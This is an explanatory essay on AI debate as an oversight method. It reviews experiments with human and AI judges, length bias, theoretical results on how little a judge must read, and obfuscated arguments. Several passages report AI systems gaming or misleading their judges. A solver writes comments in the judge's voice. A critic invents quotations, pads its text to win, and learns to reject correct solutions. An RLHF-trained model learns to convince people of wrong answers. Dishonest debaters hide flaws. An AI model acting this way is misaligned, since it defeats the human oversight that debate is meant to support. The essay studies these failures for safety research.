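By this measure, the average judge in the human debates did better than they would have by giving up at the start. In the other three conditions the average judge did worse, because the formula deducts heavily for confident mistakes and also deducts for every round.

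Michael and colleagues call debate more efficient because debates took about a third fewer rounds than consultancies. But judges saved less reading than that, because debaters filled more of their space. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters of argument in a debate and 4,000 in a consultancy. The comparison also doesn't show that brevity made judges more accurate, because the judges decided when to stop and presumably stopped sooner when the answer was clear. Comparing long and short briefs from different cases raises a similar problem.

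GPT-4's debates contained almost as much text per round as the human debates but only about a third as much newly quoted text, and GPT-4 often repeated passages it had already quoted. A length cap is therefore a poor indicator of how much evidence reaches the judge.

Two studies in 2024 used AI models as debaters. Akbir Khan and colleagues again hid the text from the judges. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who saw neither the text nor a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges. They added mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge could see the whole question. On those problems, debate did little better than asking the judge for the answer directly.

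The judge's access to the evidence probably explains much of the difference between the two. If the judge can't see the story, every honest quotation gives them new information, and a longer debate has room for more quotations. Michael and colleagues point out that in a long enough debate, the debaters could reveal the entire story. If the judge can already see everything, more text helps only by improving the judge's reasoning.

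It is harder to say why Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed. The number of rounds is unlikely to fully explain it, since an average of 2.7 is not many more than two. The judges' questions may not have mattered much either. Khan and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting judges ask questions, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports the same from a preliminary test with AI judges. Skilled debaters and verified quotations are more likely explanations, but neither team varied these features one at a time.

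### People judging current AI models

Researchers have since tested debate on questions about which judges already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on factual claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people online and used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. The statements in one pair differed on whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research.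 Each debater had three turns, which the researchers capped at 100 words each to keep people's attention. The judge had at most 600 words to read, which takes under three minutes at an ordinary speed. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

The judges chose a statement before and after reading, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Two of the groups later discussed the debate, but the figures below are from before those discussions.

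| Group | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Carro and colleagues emphasize a statistically significant 16-point gain in accuracy among people who judged alone. But that group happened to start well below 50%, so judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gained almost nine points. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 members, too few for its final accuracy of 57.6% to be clearly better than chance. Its nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance. The evidence is firmer if we count everybody who read a debate about the statement they were judging. About 59% of them were right afterwards, which is better than chance but still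 leaves many mistakes.

Discussion didn't improve the human groups' accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Combining the judges' separate answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges on the same debates were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models had little to gain because they already knew many of the answers.

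All of these experiments compare debate with a fairly weak alternative, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A good chatbot is usually right and would normally argue for the answer it considers correct. Researchers call this more realistic arrangement open consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several forms of assistance for human judges, using a modern frontier model, and none did better than open consultancy. The paper also reports no known published experiment with human judges and such a model in which any oversight method did better. Carro and colleagues' experiment isn't an exception, because they assigned the consultant's answers.

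### When one side writes more

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing how argument length affects human judges. In the experiment, AI models debated who committed the crime in four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each debater spoke three times, first to present facts, then to argue, then to rebut. The 369 judges had not read the stories, and each judged one debate.

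In some versions, the researchers lengthened one side's arguments by adding a second supporting reason, with its facts and an explanation. They did this for the true side in some debates and the false side in others, to separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of being right. The longer side gained 11.1 percentage points. With only 72 judges in these versions, the margin of error runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 22.3, so the result just misses statistical significance. In other versions, one side used technical jargon, used logical fallacies or kept returning to an opening fact. Across all four tricks, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side that used them, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

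Even if the gain is real, it may come from the added content rather than from length. The extra text gave the judge another reason to believe that side, and a judge should normally give some weight to a relevant reason. The researchers also left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent couldn't answer the new reason as it could in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only versions that swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the effect is probably larger than that of a typical longer argument. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a risk in giving one side more space than of a risk in wordiness.

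Most judges did not notice the manipulation. Of those who read a debate with one lengthened side, 35% could say afterwards which side had argued in a biased way, and 21% could also identify wordiness as the problem. Lengthening was still the easiest of the four tricks to recognize.

In the same experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. The gap could reflect an advantage to speaking first or a difference in difficulty between the stories, because that debater always went first in the same two stories and second in the other two. Finding out would require running each story in both orders.

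*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect of length during training, with an AI judge. One copy of a Google Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and another copy criticized the solution. A weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. The more often the judge rejected the solution, the more reward the critic received. In early runs without a length cap, the critic's texts grew much longer, and the judge soon rejected almost every solution, including correct ones. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias towards long text.

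They then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted reward in proportion to any excess, which stopped the takeover. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained with the same judge but no critic, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew to be correct. More importantly, accuracy held up as training went on. In the runs without a critic, accuracy fell, and the solver had learned to fool the judge, for instance by writing comments in the judge's own voice.

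Accuracy was similar under the three caps, which suggests that the exact limit doesn't matter much between 50 and 150 words. This is weak evidence, though, because each cap had only one standard training run. At 150 words, the critic also became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. But a tight cap can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error, according to Kenton and colleagues. They did not cap the solution, so their results don't show how long an opening argument should be.

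In a separate test without a critic, the researchers asked the solver to divide its solution into numbered steps and limited the number of characters in each. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster, even though small steps might seem easier to check. The researchers guess that the model diverted effort from the mathematics to the format.

### Do extra rounds help?

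*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested what rebuttals add when an AI judge decides whether a proposed solution is correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see both the problem and the solution. A critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and then both sides argued for two rounds. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that averages the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

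The researchers then removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening opinion, and the judges did just as well. Almost all of the benefit came from hearing one independent critic, so the judges could have skipped the remaining rounds.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objection instead of summarizing it. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. Giving a judge more to read can apparently lead the judge to check less.

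Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a rebuttal either with their normal judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. This judge could rarely solve the problems alone and was easier to fool, and the critic learned to invent quotations and claim errors that weren't there. When the solver could reply to the critique, accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply.

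*MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-grading system in which one AI model argues for a high score, a second objects, and a third assigns the score. Adding another round of debate sharply reduced the agreement between the assigned scores and the reference scores. The developers suspect that longer exchanges bring in more wordiness, digression and contradiction, but they did not test this explanation separately. Grading an essay is also quite different from choosing between two answers.

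These results are consistent with each other if a rebuttal mainly helps judges who can't check the critic's claims unaided. A hurried person may be such a judge. But Kenton and colleagues' weakened model could read a 150-word rebuttal in full without neglecting the rest of the debate, while a person short of time would have to give something else less attention, possibly the first round.

### Length bias and how to correct for it

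Length can lead a judge to err, either by preferring longer text or by understanding it less well. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested for the first error in 2023, in an early study of AI models as judges. They took 23 answers that contained lists, reworded the items without adding information, and placed the reworded list before the original. Two of the models they tested preferred the padded answer 91% of the time. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, did so only 9% of the time. This is clearer evidence about the preference for length than the detective experiment provides, because the added text had no new content. It also shows that a better judge can resist simple padding, although Kenton and colleagues' judge was a much later model and was still misled by long critiques from a critic trained to beat it.

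*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) documents the difficulty AI models have in understanding long arguments. Models ranked the arguments in online debates by strength, and the researchers compared these rankings with those of a formal method based on how the arguments support and attack each other. With plain instructions, the models matched the formal ranking best on the shortest arguments and did worse on long ones. Worked examples and prompts to reason step by step kept their performance roughly level across all lengths. These are easy remedies for an AI judge, but the study does not show whether they would work for people.

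The usual correction for a preference is statistical. Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares two models' answers. They fit a regression that predicts which answer the judge will prefer, with the difference in length as one of the factors. In simplified form,

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × d

where P is the probability that the judge prefers model A's answer, a represents everything about A other than length, d measures how much longer A's answer is, and b is the strength of the judge's length bias. The corrected result is the prediction when d is zero. Suppose that a is 0.1 and b × d is 0.5. The judge then prefers A about 65% of the time, but after the correction A's win rate is only about 52%.

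This correction brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to rankings based on human votes. But like the regressions on brief length, it doesn't separate useful material from padding. Developers who used it to adjust verdicts in debate training might penalize a debater who needed the space to explain an error.

Kenton and colleagues' cap instead limits how far the critic can exploit the judge's bias, without changing the bias itself. If both sides have the same cap, neither debater can gain much by writing more than the other. But judges may still follow two long arguments less well than two short ones.

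### Judges with little time

When QuALITY was created, some people had only 45 seconds with a text and others had as long as they wanted. For the early debates, Michael and colleagues used only questions that most of the hurried readers had missed and all of the others had answered correctly. Skimming did lead people to wrong answers on these questions, but the researchers chose them for that reason, so we can't tell from them how often skimming leads to wrong answers in general.

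In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. They compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on human approval. After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but it was better at convincing people. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on QuALITY questions and by 18 on programming problems. Everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase more time would have prevented.

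The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic also misled its AI judge, and adding a critic with a word cap largely prevented this. Debate is therefore a plausible remedy for the problem that Wen and colleagues found. But a debater can also learn to mislead, as the critic without a word cap did, and no one has yet trained debaters with hurried people as judges to see which effect is stronger.

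People miss things in short debates, too. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly, about 24 in all. In 38% of them, the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge hadn't taken it in. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The judges were colleagues in a research project who competed on a leaderboard, and the transcripts averaged about 1,000 words. Judges from outside the project, with longer transcripts and less interest in the result, would presumably miss more.

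In 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. (One debate could have several faults, so the percentages overlap.) A tighter length limit might have helped some of the inattentive judges, but it could have forced honest debaters to leave out more evidence.

In one of Liu and colleagues' detective stories, some judges favored an obvious clue over the decisive one. A guest steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom during a party. Colonel Barrow's baggy coat has huge pockets where he could easily hide it, but the thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence, 29 were right. Of the other 16, only 4 were right, and many had settled on the colonel's pockets. All of these judges had seen every turn of the debate, because the software made them wait on each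 one before continuing. Some may have read the clue about the heel marks without recognizing what it meant, and a shorter transcript wouldn't necessarily prevent that mistake.

If judges knew when they had understood enough, they could stop early on easy debates and save their time for the hard ones. The evidence on whether judges can tell is inconsistent. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61% of judgments were right in the two groups that judged alone or before a discussion with other people, compared with 75% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure, which was better than their average but still overconfident. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

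## How little of a debate can a judge read and still decide correctly?

In theory, a judge can correctly decide a debate about a million-step computation after reading 23 bits, about as much data as three letters. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a single faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Most of the conditions for this result don't hold when people read prose. But the result distinguishes how much the debaters write from how much the judge has to read, which are easy to confuse.

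### Checking one step in a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, introduced debate query complexity, a measure of how much the judge has to read. It applies to yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits. Both debaters know the input, and they take turns writing bits, one arguing for yes and the other for no. The judge can look up any bit of the input or the transcript, choosing each one based on what earlier bits revealed. Each bit the judge looks up counts as one query, and the length of the transcript doesn't count. The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of queries that lets the debater who is right win whatever the opponent does.

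Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose Alice adds up 1,000 receipts and writes down the running total after each one. Bob says she made a mistake on line 412. Her total on line 411 is $18,240, receipt 412 is for $35, and her total on line 412 is $18,375. It should be $18,275, so Bob wins. The judge only has to do one addition and can ignore the other 999 receipts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to circuits of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice argues that the circuit outputs 0, and Bob argues that it outputs 1.

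1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, then looks up its output and its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the output doesn't follow from the inputs, or if he named the final gate and Alice wrote 1 for it. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the right answer is 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the right answer is 1, Alice concedes the debate by writing 1 for the final gate. If she writes 0 instead, she must have given at least one gate a value that doesn't follow from its inputs, since otherwise the circuit would end in the right answer. Bob can then win by naming that gate.

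It takes log₂(s) bits to identify one gate among s, and the check takes three more, so

queries ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a million gates, log₂(s) is about 19.9, so the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and three to check it, 23 in total. Doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze a debate that narrows the dispute one move at a time, as Alice and Bob did when they argued about Alaska and Bali. The debaters start at the final gate and work back towards the input. If Alice claims that an AND gate outputs 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so she points to one that she says is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob says the gate outputs 1 and points to one of its inputs that he says is 1. After one move for each layer of the circuit, they reach a single bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads all the moves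 and that one bit, so the number of queries is at most the circuit's depth (its number of layers) plus one.

The two methods differ greatly for a deep circuit, such as one with n² gates in n layers and an input of n = 1,000 bits.

| Method | Debaters write | Judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the dispute | 1,000 bits | 1,001 bits |
| Cross-examination | about 1,000,000 bits | 23 bits |

The debaters write about a thousand times as much under cross-examination, and the judge reads about a fortieth as much.

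### How far the result goes

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem, a number of queries proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues had shown debate can solve. The converse also holds, so debates with so few queries can't solve anything beyond this class. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, which means that the judge may also use a fixed set of notes for each input length.)

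The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's work. Normally the judge has to read the transcript and calculate who won. In the new debate, Alice writes out that calculation too, Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step.

The judge can't do much better than this. If every bit of the input can affect the answer, the judge must be able to query any of the n bits. Each query has two possible results, so a judge who makes ℓ queries can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different bits, counting every possible sequence of results. The judge therefore needs at least about log₂(n) queries. That is 20 for a million-bit input, and choosing the queries at random would save about three at most.

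Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a judge needs only around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. This is slightly too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum, and the upper bound depends on how much calculation the judge would otherwise have to do. If that calculation takes n³ gates, where n is the input length, it takes 10¹⁸ gates for a million bits and the upper bound is 63 queries, which is still very little reading.

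Alice has to write a million bits, even though the judge will read few of them, so that she commits to one complete account before she knows which gate Bob will name. If she could fill in the values after hearing his objection, she could make any single step look correct. The debaters can still skip any round that the judge would never look at, so a debate that takes ℓ queries needs at most 2^ℓ rounds, or about 8.4 million for 23 queries.

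In the same procedure, an argument could have 10,000 numbered sentences, each of which follows from at most two earlier ones. At 20 words a sentence, a person would need about 14 hours to read it all. The judge would read only Bob's objection, the disputed sentence and the two it rests on, which would take about 20 seconds. A cap like the courts' 13,000 words would rule out this debate, even though the judge would have far less to read than with an ordinary brief.

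### Judges who can hear only a few facts

The economists Glazer and Rubinstein studied a similar problem in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), long before anyone proposed AI debate. In their model, a listener must choose between two sides. Five facts matter equally, each favors one side, and the right choice is the side that at least three of them favor. The debaters know all five facts and can't lie about them, but the listener has time to hear only two.

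One of their examples is a dispute over which of two television channels is better, with one expert report for each weekday. Each report favors one channel, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The aim is to find a rule that leads the listener to the wrong channel in as few of these as possible.

The listener could ask channel A's advocate to name any two days on which A was better, but this gives the wrong answer in all 10 cases in which A won exactly two days. The listener would do better to require two days from the same group, either Monday to Wednesday or Thursday and Friday. If A won three days or more, at least two of them must be in the same group, so the advocate can always name a pair. The listener is then wrong only in the four cases in which A won exactly two days and both are in the same group: Monday and Tuesday, Monday and Wednesday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and Thursday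 and Friday.

Bringing in the other advocate can reduce the mistakes further.

| What the debaters do | Rule | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts | Any two will do | 10 |
| One debater presents two facts | Both must come from the same group | 4 |
| Each presents one fact at the same time | Best possible | 5 |
| One presents a fact, then the other answers with one | Best possible | 3 |
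| One lists three facts, then the other tries to refute one | The list wins unless the other side refutes a fact | 0 |

The last rule, which Glazer and Rubinstein mention only in a comment, works like a small cross-examination. Unlike the other rules, which allow only proven facts, it lets a debater make a claim without proving it. If A won at least three days, its advocate can truthfully list three of them, and the opponent can't refute any. If A won two or fewer, any list of three contains a false claim, which the opponent can prove false. In both cases, the listener needs proof of at most one fact.

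The rule with three mistakes is also difficult to use. It specifies which replies count against which facts, and for some pairs neither fact counts as an answer to the other, although all five are equally important. People do have some intuitions about which replies are better. Of 58 students, 69% thought Wednesday's report was a better answer to Tuesday's than Thursday's was. But Glazer and Rubinstein expect real debates to use rules that people can easily put into words. In another example, the facts concern five cities, two of them in the Far East. The best simple rule for a fact and a reply requires a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another one, and any other city with one from outside the Far East, and it produces seven mistakes.

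Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, removed the opponent and let the listener check one fact. In one example, a lawyer wants a suspect released because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one of them. The judge does best by asking the lawyer what each witness will say, investigating one at random, and releasing the suspect if the lawyer was right about that witness. If the witnesses contradict each other, the lawyer can tell the truth and always win. If they agree, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge discovers this half the time. An opponent who knew both testimonies could direct the judge to the misreported one, so the judge could catch the misreport every time.

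Letting the speaker choose what the listener checks can reduce errors even without an opponent. Suppose a job applicant's score in each of two earlier jobs is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An employer wants the two scores to add up to at least 1 but can check only one of them. If the employer always checks the first job and hires anyone who scored at least 0.5 there, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. If the applicant chooses which job is checked and needs a score of at least two-thirds, only a sixth are wrong, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

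### When each argument reveals only a little

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled debates in which each argument reveals one true fact and the judge will hear at most N facts from each side. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, an honest debater can reveal them all, and the judge decides correctly. If it depends on N + 1, the judge's final error can be as large as possible.

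Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its bolts are tight, and each debater can report on 10. If each bolt is as likely to be loose as tight, a judge who learns that 10 are tight still gives the bridge only a 50% chance of being safe. The dishonest debater can talk about something else. With cross-examination, one debater, Alice, would claim that all 11 bolts are tight, and the other, Bob, would have to name a loose one, so the judge would need to check only that bolt. Kovařík and Carey left such broader claims out of their model to keep it simple, but they consider adding them especially promising.

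A dishonest debater can also stall by raising serious but unlikely problems. The honest debater then has to use one or more turns to explain why each problem doesn't arise. If this happens often enough, the judge loses patience before the honest debater has made its case.

The outlook is better if some facts matter much more than others. Kovařík and Carey considered arguments that reveal only part of a fact, such as the city where somebody lives but not the address. They represented each fact as a number between 0 and 1. The first argument about it reveals which half of the range the number is in, the next reveals which quarter, and so on. They also assumed that the first fact can change the answer by at most half of some amount L, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on. After N arguments from each side, the error is then at most

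L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. If L is 100 points, the error is at most 25 points after four arguments a side, 12.5 after nine and about 6 after 16. A judge can therefore stop early and still be roughly right. This wouldn't help with the bridge, where the last bolt matters as much as the first.

Kovařík and Carey also give a rule for stopping early when each argument is independent evidence and both debaters present their strongest arguments first. Each debater's remaining arguments can then be no stronger than their latest one. If the losing side has five turns left, the judge can use its latest argument to calculate the most those turns could add, and can stop reading if that isn't enough to change the result.

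### An experiment with four or six pixels

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested a judge that saw only four or six of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. Two AI debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels. The researchers had trained the judge, a neural network, to recognize digits from the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

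| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its digit | Debate, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the judge saw four pixels, only two of them chosen by the honest debater, it was right 85.2% of the time if the liar had to name its digit at the start. This was a demanding test because the liar could try each of the nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, it won if the judge settled on any wrong one, and accuracy was about 25 points lower. As in cross-examination, the judge could decide correctly with little evidence because the liar had to stick to one answer.

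Commitment also made the order of turns less important. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it went second but only 51.0% when it went first. With commitment, it won 86.7% of the time going second and 83.8% going first. Kovařík and Carey recommend treating a large gap between the two orders as a warning that the debate probably isn't leading to the truth.

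The lies that still worked mostly involved eights and nines. For example, it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater couldn't show the blank space where an 8 would have had a line. Sometimes the decisive evidence is that something is missing, and a debate needs a way to present that evidence.

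The debaters could run the judge's network thousands of times before each move to see how it would react, which they couldn't do with a human judge. The baseline was also random pixels rather than pixels chosen by a single adviser, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having an opponent.

### Does this work when a person reads prose?

The 23-query result holds only if the question breaks into steps that the judge can check in isolation, the judge makes no mistakes, and the debaters can do all the necessary work. People make mistakes and can rarely check a sentence of prose in isolation, and many important questions don't break into such steps.

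The force of a sentence depends on its context, whereas a logic gate works the same way anywhere in a circuit. In the vacation debate, the judge needs to know when the trip starts to see whether it matters that an expedited passport takes two weeks. A debater can also mislead the judge by leaving something out, which gives the opponent no false sentence to point to.

Isolated checks might still work for some technical arguments. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice must name the first mistake, so she can't switch to another when Bob answers. Eventually they disagree about a single inference, and the judge may be able to check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. But Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement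 that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

A judge's mistakes are especially damaging when the verdict depends on one check, because a debater chooses what the judge will check. Suppose Alice's argument has 10,000 correct steps and the judge would wrongly reject 1% of them. If Bob picked a step at random, Alice would lose 1% of the time. But if Bob can predict which 100 steps the judge would get wrong, he can point to one and win every time. Carro and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit people's biases and prior beliefs, which researchers call "judge hacking."

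Asking more people helps if their mistakes are random, but it may take an enormous number of them. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2023) designed debates that can handle judgments that vary. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out one such debate in detail. At each step, Alice states the probability of a particular answer. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge estimates the true probability from

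r = 192 × d² × log(100)

independent answers. Here d is 150K, rounded up, and K measures how much small errors in individual steps can change the final result. If K is 1, r is roughly 20 million or more, because the judge has to detect an error as small as 1/600. These numbers come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version could surely use far fewer answers. But even a large number of answers wouldn't correct a bias that most people share.

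Holland and colleagues mainly worry that a debater can win honestly and still influence the judge in other ways. It can choose which true claims to present, or shift its stated probabilities by amounts too small to lose the debate. In their model, the hidden information that reaches the judge this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for persistent shifts across several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

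The general theorem is even harder to apply to people, because Alice has to write out the judge's own calculation. She could do that for a simple program, but nobody can write down every step a person takes to reach a verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgment and opaque AI judges among their open problems. They also leave open whether debates between real language models can be decided with so few queries.

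Not every question can be broken into checkable steps, either. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), research on scalable oversight generally assumes there is some way to certify a correct answer. This assumption is plausible for a mathematical proof, but much less so for a question such as which of two immigration policies is better.

Some questions that involve weighing evidence can be set up so that the judge needs to read only a little. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a claim that the judge will accept if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 meet this standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one if he picks one paper at random, and about a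 95% chance if he picks ten. But if Alice lists only 50 papers, a single wrong one would leave her without a majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. This seems sensible when each step depends on fallible human judgment, since an argument that fails if one judgment in 50 is wrong doesn't deserve much trust. But an honest debater whose claim really rests on a narrow majority has to find a sturdier argument for it or lose.

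Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters have unlimited ability. Debates about a circuit with a million gates don't need this assumption, because Bob can run the computation himself and compare each value with Alice's. But for the hardest problems in PSPACE, the number of steps the honest debater needs might grow exponentially with the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2023 protocols reduce this to a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially many. Nobody has shown, though, that the judge can always read as little when the debaters' ability is limited. Bob might be sure that Alice's conclusion is false but unable to find the step where she went wrong.

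## When can a long argument hide a flaw that the opponent cannot find?

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people at OpenAI and, in *Debate update* (2020), called an argument obfuscated if both debaters know it is wrong but neither can say where. The risk is greatest when a conclusion depends on every one of many steps and the opponent can't tell which step is false. A length cap only partly solves the problem, because it also excludes long true arguments. Researchers have since proposed two main solutions, but both work only for certain kinds of argument.

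In the OpenAI debates, people who knew physics argued about problems such as how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Debaters had to split each answer into smaller claims so that they couldn't dodge criticism. The debate then moved to one of those claims, and the process repeated until the judge could decide the last one. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

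### How to build an argument that nobody can fault

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Its factors are extremely hard to find, but a fast test can show that they exist without revealing them. Alice, the dishonest debater, has to argue that the number has no factors. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no factor smaller than X.
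2. RSA-2048 has no factor larger than X.

Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one claim is false. But if he could reliably tell which one, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows a quick way to do that. When Bob presents the proof that his test works, Alice can make the same complaint, that it contains a mistake she can't locate.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so Alice's failure to find a mistake counts against her. They worry more about arguments that look like ordinary honest reasoning.

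They also give a general way to construct such an argument in formal logic. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that both debaters consider about 50% likely, and argues that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. If A is false, her first step is wrong, and her second is true because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. If A is true, her second step is wrong because F is false. Exactly one step is therefore wrong, but Bob can't say which without knowing whether A is true.

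Alice can defend each step in the same way, using a new uncertain statement every time. Each round doubles the number of steps, and exactly one of them is still false. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and as far as either debater knows, any of them could be the false one.

In a physics debate, Alice would choose supporting claims that sound like an honest debater's and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. Bob may sense that her approach is odd, since experienced physicists know which methods usually keep a problem simple. But he would have trouble proving it to a judge who has never solved such problems.

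The evidence for all this is informal. Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that the team had written and looked over a number of these arguments, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works.

### What ten checks can find

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the judge has time to check ten. The judge's chance of finding the false step depends on how much the opponent knows about where it is.

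| What Bob can tell the judge | Chance that ten checks find the false step |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its location | 1% |
| It is in this group of 100 steps | 10% |
| It is one of these ten steps | 100% |
| It is this step | 100%, after one check |

Without Bob's help, the judge learns almost nothing from the ten checks. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, ten checks that find no error lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 49.7%. Training would also have little effect, since Alice would get away with an argument containing one false step 99 times out of 100.

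The judge can't reject every argument that a critic says has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say that about a sound argument. Honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. In the examples that Barnes and Christiano published, about 30 claims covered less than half of an honest argument. The debaters disagreed only slightly about each final claim. At most, one was about 100% confident and the other about 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

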